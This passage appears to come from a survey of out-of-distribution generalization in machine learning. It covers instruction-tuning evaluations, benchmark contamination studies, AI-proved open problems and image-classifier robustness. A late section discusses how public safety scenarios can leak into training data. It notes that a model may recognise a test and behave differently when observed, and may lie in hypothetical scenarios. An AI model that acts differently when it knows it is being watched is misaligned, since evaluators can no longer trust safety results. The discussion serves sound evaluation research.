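These results don't show that meta-learning fails in general. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation* also presents an addition to meta-learning that consistently beat fine-tuning on new domains. In first experiments with *Meta-Album* (2023), a benchmark of many image collections, accuracy was lower across domains than within one, though not dramatically. Fine-tuning also beat MAML in those experiments. Someone choosing a method for X-rays would learn little from a ranking on new ImageNet classes, even though the classes are called "unseen" in both cases.

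### In-context learning and held-out task clusters

Brown and colleagues brought the vocabulary of meta-learning to language models. They describe GPT-3's pretraining as the outer loop, in which the model learns a broad set of skills from text. The inner loop is *in-context learning*, in which the model reads an instruction or some worked examples in the prompt and continues the pattern without any change to its parameters.

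"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" notes that GPT-3's few-shot learning, like the older kind, relies on a broad distribution of tasks, which for GPT-3 is "implicit in the pre-training data". Finn and colleagues defined their distribution by two ranges of numbers, so anyone can check whether a new wave falls inside it. No one can make the same check against the tasks contained in a large part of the web. GPT-3's developers dealt with this partly by inventing tasks that were unlikely to be in the training text, such as unscrambling words or using a made-up word after reading its definition. They report that GPT-3 showed some proficiency at these when given examples. But freezing layers, as Raghu and colleagues did, can't show whether GPT-3 learned the tasks or recognized them, because in-context learning changes no parameters.

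*Instruction tuning* made the set of tasks explicit again, at least for one stage of training. Developers fine-tune a language model on many tasks, each written as an instruction with a correct answer, and then test it on other tasks. Different datasets often pose nearly the same problem, so two early projects, FLAN and T0, grouped their tasks into clusters and held out whole clusters. *OPT-IML* (Iyer, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes both. FLAN's developers trained a separate model for each test cluster on all the other clusters. T0's developers trained on 50 datasets and tested on 11 tasks from four held-out clusters.

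A held-out cluster is a more demanding test than a new sine wave. If a model has had no instruction tuning on a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it can't succeed just by repeating what it learned from another dataset for the same task. The task may still have appeared in its pretraining data.

### Three levels of novelty in OPT-IML

Iyer and colleagues merged eight task collections into a set of 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories and used it to tune OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They tested the models at three levels: new examples of training tasks, new tasks from training categories, and tasks from categories left out of training entirely. To prevent leaks, they searched for runs of 13 tokens shared between training and test tasks, and manually inspected about 14,000 pairs of tasks with more than a slight overlap.

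They then varied the number of training tasks for the 30-billion-parameter model. The table shows the average score across the categories at each level, for prompts without examples. Scores run from 0 to 100 and combine accuracy with a measure of how closely the model's text matches a reference answer.

| Training tasks | New examples of training tasks | New tasks, familiar categories | New categories |
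|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44 | 15 | 34 |
| 64 | 45 | 21 | 40 |
| 256 | 44 | 27 | 46 |
| 1,024 | 45 | 37 | 53 |
| 1,531 | 44 | 37 | 54 |

With 1,515 more training tasks, scores stayed the same on the tasks that had been in training all along but rose by about 20 points at both other levels. A developer who measured only new examples of familiar tasks would have concluded that the extra tasks were useless. The reverse mistake is also possible, since scores can rise on new tasks without improving on old ones.

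We can't tell from the rows which level is hardest, because each level consists of different tasks. New categories score highest at the end partly because they include grammar correction, where copying the sentence unchanged would probably match most of the reference answer. Question answering appears at two levels, so it allows a somewhat fairer comparison. Its score stayed between 86 and 88 on SQuAD, which was always in training, and rose from 15 to 65 on RACE, which was kept out of training.

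Part of the gain on new categories seems to come from learning what kind of answer people expect. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average for new categories rose from 61 after training on 16 tasks to 71 after training on all of them, a gain of about 10 points, compared with about 20 without examples. The examples show the model the format, so it has less to learn from instruction tuning.

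A low score can also reflect a failure to follow the required format. When Iyer and colleagues added conversations to the training data, the model scored worse at detecting stereotypes. They looked at its answers and found that it was failing to produce the required format. A safety team that saw only the score might have wrongly concluded that the model had become more biased.

The levels also depend on who drew the categories. Iyer and colleagues merged "hate speech detection" with "toxic language detection". Had they kept them separate, they could have trained on one and reported the other as a new category. They acknowledge that assigning tasks to categories is subjective, and point out that developers can rewrite a toxicity test as a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The same problem would arise for a model trained to refuse questions about explosives and tested on questions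 about poisons. Poisons could be counted as a new category or as a new task in an old one, so a report should name both subjects.

Sometimes loose boundaries turn out not to matter. The 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML averaged 65.7% on 15 of FLAN's test tasks, and FLAN averaged 62.3%. All 15 came from categories that FLAN's training had left out, but four of them came from categories that OPT-IML had trained on. This looks like an unfair advantage. On the other 11, however, OPT-IML's lead was larger, at 62.2% to 57.7%. (The two models also differ in size and pretraining, so the lead can't be credited to the number of training tasks alone.)

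### Linear functions beyond the training region

To find out whether a model can go beyond its task distribution, researchers need a task space that they can map completely. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues built one from linear functions. Each function multiplies ten input numbers by ten weights and adds up the results:

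y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Each function's weights form an arrow of length 1 in ten-dimensional space, so every function is a point on a sphere. The angle between two arrows measures how different their functions are. At 0° the functions are the same, at 90° their outputs are unrelated, and at 180° one always gives the negative of the other.

The researchers trained 12 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch. Each prompt contained up to 50 inputs, all paired with their outputs except the last, whose output the model had to predict. Each model's training functions came only from a cap, the part of the sphere within a certain angle of a fixed pole. Across the models, this angle ranged from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. The researchers then tested each model on functions from narrow bands at every distance from the pole.

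Models trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new functions from inside the cap and worse on functions outside it. From about 120°, the models did roughly equally well everywhere, including on functions close to the opposite pole. With noise in the outputs, the change came at about 135°. These thresholds are approximate because the caps grew in steps of 15°.

We can convert the angles into shares of the task space. In ten dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers more of the surface than it seems to.

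| Training cap | Share of all the functions | Performance outside the cap, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | under 1% | poor, but better than using the nearest training function |
| 90° | 50% | clearly worse than inside |
| 120° | 94% | about as good as inside |

The model trained on 94% of the space, but the functions in the remaining 6% are not close copies of the ones in training. The opposite pole is 60° from the edge of the cap. A model that answered with the nearest training function would have an average squared error of 1 there, as bad as always answering zero. The share of the space covered in training also doesn't seem to determine the threshold. When Goddard and colleagues reduced the problem to three dimensions, where a 120° cap covers only 75% of the sphere, the change still came at around 120°. Using two or three layers instead of ten didn't move the threshold either.

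The models succeeded outside the cap because they had not fully specialized in the functions inside it. An ideal statistician who assumed that new functions, like the training functions, all came from the cap would never answer with one from outside it. That assumption rules out other functions, but it helps when there is little data. With only a few examples in the prompt, models trained on small caps beat ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function, on functions from their own cap. Models trained on large caps performed much like least squares and could handle any direction. The one-number sine-wave model made the same tradeoff when it moved only halfway to the measurement.

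Training on a wide region was not enough for models to generalize if the training functions were few. In a second experiment, Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models, varying the size of the cap and the number of distinct functions in it (from 4 to 2,048). Some models failed on new functions from inside the cap. Others handled those but failed on functions from outside it, and a third group succeeded on both. An ordinary meta-learning test, which uses new draws from the training distribution, would identify the first group but couldn't distinguish the second from the third.

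This is real generalization beyond the task distribution, but it is limited. All the functions are linear, so a single method solves them all, and only the direction of the arrow is new. The threshold also varied with the task. It was about 135° for a yes-or-no version, and about 60° or 135° for simple nonlinear functions, depending on how the researchers chose the weights. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers largely failed after other changes, for instance when the test functions were at right angles to all the training functions.

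Goddard and colleagues could detect the change at 120° because they knew the whole task space and the distance between any two tasks in it. They note that similarity is harder to define for other kinds of problem. There is no agreed way to measure how different answering a medical question is from running a hospital's computer network, or what share of an assistant's possible tasks its training has covered.

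## Language model benchmarks when the training data is unknown or overlaps the test

Goddard and colleagues knew every function their models had trained on. But developers of commercial language models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of a *benchmark* (a standard test for comparing models) a model has trained on. The developers may not know either, because the data are too large to read and the developers' filters miss most kinds of overlap with the benchmark.

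### How test material gets into training data

Suppose a benchmark contains this question: "Maria has 24 pencils and gives a third of them to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" Training data can help a model answer it in several ways.

| Training text | Relation to the test question |
|---|---|
| the same question, on a web page that quotes the benchmark | exact copy |
| "A shop had 24 lamps and sold one in three. How many remain?" | semantic duplicate |
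| thousands of other short arithmetic problems with worked answers | practice on the same kind of task |

A *semantic duplicate* is a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. A model can also practice the same kind of task without training on anything that overlaps a particular test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this *training on the test task* in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it malpractice, whereas everyone agrees that the test questions themselves should stay out of training.

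Benchmark content can also enter training data less directly. *BAITBENCH* (2026) mentions datasets derived from a benchmark, which can carry its content into training without repeating its wording.

### What n-gram filters catch

Developers usually guard against contamination by searching the training data for strings of text that also appear in the benchmark. An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. A developer might, for example, list every 13-gram in the benchmark and remove any training document that contains one. GPT-3's developers looked for shared 13-grams, and GPT-4's looked for shared runs of 50 characters.

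The question about Maria has 20 words, and so eight 13-grams, so the filter would find a copy of it. The longest run of words it shares with the question about lamps is "how many". To catch the question about lamps, a filter would have to match those two words, and it would then also remove every other document containing them.

Some benchmark authors add a *canary string*, a random sequence of characters that developers can search for in their training data. The search won't find questions that were copied without the string. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) recommends canaries for detecting contamination, and also recommends families of training tasks that don't overlap with the test.

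Comparing the meaning of training and test items takes more work than matching their text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check that combines exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. It compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, or about 5 million possible pairs. That number is manageable, but pretraining data contain far more documents.

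### A search of Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates of benchmark questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data. They searched a 1% random sample of the pretraining data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text in total. They used a separate model to turn each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieved the training texts whose embeddings were most similar to each benchmark question's. They inspected the top matches by hand and, for the two programming benchmarks, used a language model to judge whether each pair was a duplicate.

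| Benchmark | Content | Duplicates in the data searched |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | short Python exercises | semantic duplicates of every problem |
| CodeForces | programming contest problems | semantic duplicates of 76% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set, and a few semantic duplicates |
| MuSR | reasoning about stories, such as murder mysteries | none |

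One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, one that contains other lists. The researchers found a function in the training data that does this, along with a short description of its input and output. Its code takes a different approach from the benchmark's solution, but a model that had learned this function could solve the problem.

Olmo 3's developers report results on ZebraLogic, but the model's reinforcement learning data contained copies of material from that benchmark. The developers have since fixed the error.

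Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because they searched only part of the data and their judge missed some duplicates. But false positives could make the figures too high. On a sample of 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates. A second model then rechecked the flagged pairs. However, the researchers considered at least 100 pairs per problem, so if both models wrongly flagged just 1.4% of non-duplicates, about three quarters of the problems would have at least one false duplicate.

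For CodeForces, a safer figure is the 28.4% of problems whose closest match was a duplicate, since counting only one match per problem leaves little room for false alarms to accumulate. The MBPP result is much more reliable because about 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1% of matches were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain.

The researchers then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had found.

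| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram match | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The table shows that a developer can run all of these filters and still leave most semantic duplicates in place. A statement that the developers "decontaminated" the training data is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is new to the model. The percentages don't measure how well the filters work on raw web text, because Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, which probably removed the duplicates that were easiest to catch.

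### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half at random and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested the model on the original questions from both halves, calling the half with duplicates in training *seen* and the other *unseen*.

They also tested the model on a *control benchmark* from a related area. If fine-tuning on MuSR stories had improved reasoning in general, scores should also have risen on TrueDetective, another set of detective stories. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and the control for MBPP was HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

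| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | none | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates, three kinds | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic | none | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates, four kinds | 28–39% | 28–37% | 49–51% |
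| MBPP | none | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, fine-tuning on duplicates of 125 questions raised accuracy by more than 20 points on the other 125 as well. Those other questions had no duplicates in the training data, so the model improved on them because it had learned something about how MuSR questions work, not because it had memorized their answers.

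Results differed on the other benchmarks. Training on exact copies of MBPP problems mostly raised accuracy on those same problems, while training on semantic duplicates raised it about equally on both halves of the benchmark. Semantic duplicates of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than 8 points, perhaps because they differed too much from the originals. About half the ZebraLogic puzzles had already been in Olmo 3's own training data, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to the model.

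Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the benchmark questions. This gave no substantial improvement on any of the three benchmarks, and they conclude that similarity of topic doesn't explain the gains. The comparison is weaker for MuSR, because nothing in the data they searched resembled a MuSR problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had also written step-by-step solutions for the duplicates, and a better teacher produced larger gains, so some of the improvement may come from the quality of the solutions.

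### Duplicates at a realistic rate

A training set of only duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in practice. If 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts are duplicates of a given MBPP problem, then duplicates make up 4 in every 10,000 examples (0.4 × 0.001).

They then fine-tuned three base models, each on three training sets. The first, the clean set, had 10,000 ordinary examples. For the second, they replaced 500 of those with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. For the third, they used four exact copies of each question instead. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 questions after ten passes through the data.

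| Model | Clean data | With exact copies | With semantic duplicates | Gain from semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three gains from semantic duplicates are statistically significant. The evidence from the two Qwen models is stronger, because their gains had already appeared after five passes. Olmo showed no difference at that point, and its later gap came partly from the clean model's accuracy falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

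The rate is realistic only for some benchmarks. It comes from MBPP, whose exercises are simple and common. The researchers applied it to MuSR, which had no natural duplicates in the data they searched. A benchmark of unusual problems may have far fewer duplicates. But developers increasingly produce training data by rephrasing existing text, which could make duplicates more common than in Olmo 3's data.

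### Better at the benchmark, but at what else?

The gain on unseen MuSR questions is generalization in the ordinary statistical sense. Fine-tuning on half of the MuSR questions lowered R_Q(f), the expected error on fresh questions from the same source Q, from about 34% to 13%. Someone who needed a model to solve MuSR stories would have good reason to prefer the fine-tuned one.

People usually cite a MuSR score as evidence about reasoning, which covers much more than MuSR stories. A gain on Q may leave the error on other reasoning problems unchanged, much as practice on sine waves didn't help with amplitudes outside the training range. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain *shallow* if it extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Comparing two models can mislead in the same way, because a 10-point lead on MuSR might reflect better reasoning or 500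 training examples that one developer unknowingly included.

Spiesberger and colleagues' evidence for the gains is stronger than their evidence that the gains don't extend further. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. A model could become noticeably better at reasoning and still fail on stories that difficult, so a flat score doesn't rule out a broader improvement. ARC-Challenge tests science knowledge more than logic. HumanEval is the best matched of the three controls, and the score on it rose almost 12 points after fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The researchers acknowledge that their controls are imperfect and recommend choosing one on which the model scores well above chance.

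The researchers conclude that benchmark gains are confounded, because general improvement and overlap with the test both contribute and the score doesn't separate them. They also warn against reading the paper as a "debunking" of language models. The duplicates found in Olmo 3's training data don't show that it is worse than its competitors in this respect. The researchers could find them only because Olmo 3's developers published the data.

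### Practice on the same kind of task

Even a perfect filter for duplicates would leave training on the test task, and there the question is how much of a model's lead comes from practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this with 56 base models on two benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer material to pretraining. Newer models often use more computing power, so they fitted

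A = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where A is accuracy, r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point at which a model begins to beat guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark. The older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, which suggests that the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

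Memorized test questions could have produced the same lead, but tests in a different format make that explanation unlikely. The standard versions of two other benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, don't show the model the answers side by side. Instead, the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, newer models led by 11 to 12 points on the same questions. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options and compared the answers' probabilities instead. Much of that lead therefore came from skill at multiple-choice questions, and there was little sign that the newer models knew more.

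The newer models may still have made progress, because the comparison holds computing power constant and models with more of it still scored higher after the adjustment. The study covers models of up to 70 billion parameters from a few years ago, so its figures don't describe the systems of late 2026.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can prevent this kind of training, and compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organizers didn't ban it, and other athletes took it up. The researchers similarly suggest giving every model the same practice before the test.

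Choosing the practice material is itself a problem. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning one model on different collections of reasoning problems can give substantially different scores. MMLU's official training questions also focus on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

### SWE-bench Verified

Contamination can lead developers to abandon a benchmark. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model must fix a problem that the project's programmers have already fixed, and hidden tests check whether the model's code works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software engineers had screened the tasks. Developers widely used it to report progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to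 do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, and the first is faulty tests. Engineers examined 138 tasks that one of its models, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected working code because they required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. The best published score was 80.9%, so much of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that a model might fail because of these flaws rather than a lack of coding ability.

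The second reason is contamination. The projects' code is public, including the fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over up to 15 turns, and found cases in which each of the three reproduced details of the original fix. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the task's description and the exact code change.

A coding benchmark can reward memory over skill when its tests check for details that the task description omits and the model has seen those details in training. One task's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. A better programmer who had never seen that version might have failed the tests.

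OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized, or how many points this added. Its examples show that contamination affected several companies' models, but they aren't enough to correct the old scores. A model that scored 80% could probably fix many real bugs, but a rise from 75% to 81% no longer indicated how much better models had become.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, on which its checks had found less contamination. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The main problem this time was the quality of the tasks, which can make a benchmark measure the wrong thing even when it is free of contamination.

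### Problems that nobody had solved

A language model that proves a mathematical statement nobody has proved before can't have copied the answer, because no training document contains the proof. Such proofs are the strongest evidence against the view that language models mostly repeat what they have practised, which everything so far might suggest.

In October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can even slightly improve on the standard approximate solutions, assuming P ≠ NP. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, has certified the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the reaction of Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that the new proof "invents a completely new bizarre code",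 which was neither of the two codes she would have expected from earlier work. An expert who knew the literature found a central part of the proof unfamiliar, which is evidence against copying, even of ideas.

The next month, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis using the company's models. The proof comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), whose title mocks the idea that language models only recombine text they have seen. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls current systems "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" and notes that dozens of open problems were solved within a few months, some by AI alone and some by people with heavy AI assistance.

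In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) attribute 78 of OpenAI's 372 results (21%) to searching for counterexamples. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. Leech and Grietzer, who also worked on the soft contamination paper, call the results "insanely impressive". Their praise is compatible with that paper, since a model can prove new theorems and still get part of its MuSR score from duplicates.

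A problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine reports that on a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, 111 changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though some had been solved years before. A model's training data could include such a solution. This is hardly plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1859.

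A new proof can also rely on known methods. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite technique that replaces one kind of geometric object with another. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding it, along with two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The training data may well have supplied the technique, but not the knowledge that it would work on these problems. Mathematicians also make discoveries by applying known techniques to new problems.

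A model can't copy the answer to an open problem from its training data, though it has probably had a great deal of practice at writing proofs. Solving an open problem shows that a system can go beyond the solutions in its training data in a field where a program can check the result. Open problems are less useful for estimating how often a system will succeed. OpenAI's model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, roughly 9%, and nobody knows how hard the next 4,000 will be. A small set of problems with a fixed grading procedure gives a more consistent measurement. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports on First Proof, for which 30 mathematicians graded four AI systems' answers to ten problems in June 2026. Between them, the systems got a passing grade on seven.

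### When safety scenarios are public

Safety tests have no equivalent of an open problem, because developers already know the behaviour they want, and so does anyone who writes about it. When researchers publish a scenario in which a model could deceive its users, journalists and bloggers retell it, often explaining what the model should have done. If a later model is trained on these retellings, its training data contains the scenario and the approved response in many different wordings, most of which an n-gram filter would miss. OpenAI concluded from SWE-bench Verified that publicly posted benchmarks, and even their solutions, can end up in training data, and this applies to safety tests too.

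It is unknown how much duplicates in the training data change safety scores. Spiesberger and colleagues tested puzzles and programming, and found that duplicates raised accuracy on unseen items by over 20 points on one benchmark and lowered it on another. Duplicates could plausibly affect refusal or honesty scores too, but we can't predict by how much from these results.

If post-training included paraphrases of AdvBench's prompts, Kaur's limit of 0.57% after a clean result would no longer hold for new prompts. The model could do worse on them, and the test result gives no limit on how much worse.

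Giving every model equal practice makes comparisons of ability fairer, but it would spoil many safety tests. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* points out that a task released as training data can't also be an uncontaminated test item.

A safety team could write new scenarios that test the same property as the published ones, keep them private, and compare the results. Suppose a model lies in 1% of the published scenarios and 8% of the new ones. If the two sets are otherwise equally difficult, familiarity with the published scenarios is a likely explanation. The model might also recognise a well-known scenario as a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that if a model can tell it is being tested, its behaviour in the test could stop predicting its behaviour in use.

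## Whether success under one shift predicts success under another

New, private test scenarios can rule out contamination, but they still test a model under only one shift. Success under one shift is often a poor guide to success under another, once researchers account for accuracy on ordinary test data. Yet a paper that says a model "generalizes OOD" usually treats generalization as an ability, and success on one shifted test as a reason to expect success on others. Early work on image classifiers seemed to support this, because models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data were usually more accurate on shifted data too.

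### Ordinary accuracy as a predictor

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. One condition was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure. All 78 models with standard training did worse on the new photographs, but their accuracy on the original test predicted their new accuracy almost perfectly, with an r² of 1.00 after rounding. (An r² of 1 means one score fully determines the other, and 0 means a straight line through the scores predicts nothing.) On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95.

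*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar trends with more than 3,000 trained models. For satellite images from later years, r² was 0.98. On variants of CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as neural networks, including half-trained networks and networks trained on 1% of the data.

The lines are straightest after a transformation, Φ⁻¹, that turns an accuracy into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Two classes form two round clouds of points, and the shift changes the distance between the clouds and their width, and also moves them in a random direction. For a classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary, and in many dimensions,

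Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

where k depends only on the shift. With k = 0.7, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy gets about 72% on the shifted data, and one with 90% gets about 82%. The result requires that the direction of the shift has nothing to do with the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifier picks the direction, the relationship can break down.

### Effective robustness

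If ordinary accuracy determined shifted accuracy completely, "generalizes OOD" would just be another way of saying that a model is accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore measure what is left over. They call it *effective robustness*:

effective robustness of f = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the model's ordinary accuracy, acc₂ is its shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is x.

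In their example, one model drops from 80% to 75% under a shift and another from 90% to 76%. They don't give β, but we can use the line with k = 0.7.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 75% | 72.2% | +2.8 points |
| Second | 90% | 76% | 81.5% | −5.5 points |

The second model classifies slightly more of the shifted images correctly, so someone who only wants the most accurate model would choose it, but its training method did not improve robustness.

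Positive effective robustness doesn't necessarily make a model more useful. Taori and colleagues tested models trained on adversarially altered images. On a test of small differences between neighbouring video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than their standard test accuracy would predict. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate under that shift than ResNet-50 without such training.

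Researchers can use this measure to test whether a model that beats expectations under one shift also does so under another. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with effective robustness to artificial changes, among models with non-standard training. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for adversarial changes. (Correlations range from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) So a model that did unusually well on corrupted images was only slightly more likely to do unusually well on new photographs.

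Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only remedy that helped under several natural shifts, and its benefits were small and inconsistent. In the best case on ImageNetV2, a model lost 7.5 points of accuracy where the line predicted 8.6. Another model, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below the line. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) found that some methods consistently helped with changes in texture but not in geography, and that no method it tested helped consistently across shifts.

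### Exceptions to the line

For some shifts, ordinary accuracy doesn't even predict accuracy after the shift. Miller and colleagues used a dataset called Camelyon17 to train models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

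Two shifts can also behave differently even if a paper could describe both as tests of "robustness to noise". When Miller and colleagues added independent random noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10's pictures, r² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the pictures.

Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even have lower accuracy under a shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained the last layer of ten networks on Camelyon17, varying the random starting point and the length of training. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. The differences in ordinary accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when the researchers added classifiers trained to rely on different features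 from one another. They also found inverse relationships of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

Such a reversal can happen when a cue that helps on one dataset causes errors on another. If the shifted photographs in Arjovsky's thought experiment showed cows in deserts and camels on pasture, a classifier that relied more on the background would do better on the ordinary photographs and worse on the shifted ones.

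Earlier studies could easily miss this inverse pattern. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all ten networks together. They warn that where the pattern holds, developers who choose a model by its ordinary accuracy will miss the best one for shifted data. Choosing by the shifted score instead would bring back the problem of selecting on the test set.

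Wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the correlation between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that, on Colored MNIST, the correlation was positive when few labels were wrong and negative when many were. It stayed positive if training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

*Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy when the data contained misleading cues. With such cues, agreement between pairs of models was higher than their accuracy, so a method that uses agreement to forecast accuracy on unlabelled data would overestimate it.

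*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports that performance on a task explains 92.4% of the variation in robustness, measured as how consistently a model answers. On IMDB, where all the models scored 95% to 97%, robustness was 81% to 94%, while on FinQA, where they typically scored around 40%, it was around 50%. This seems to support the idea of a single ability, but it doesn't establish that accuracy under one shift predicts accuracy under another, because a model can be consistently wrong.

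### One inference task, seven shifted tests

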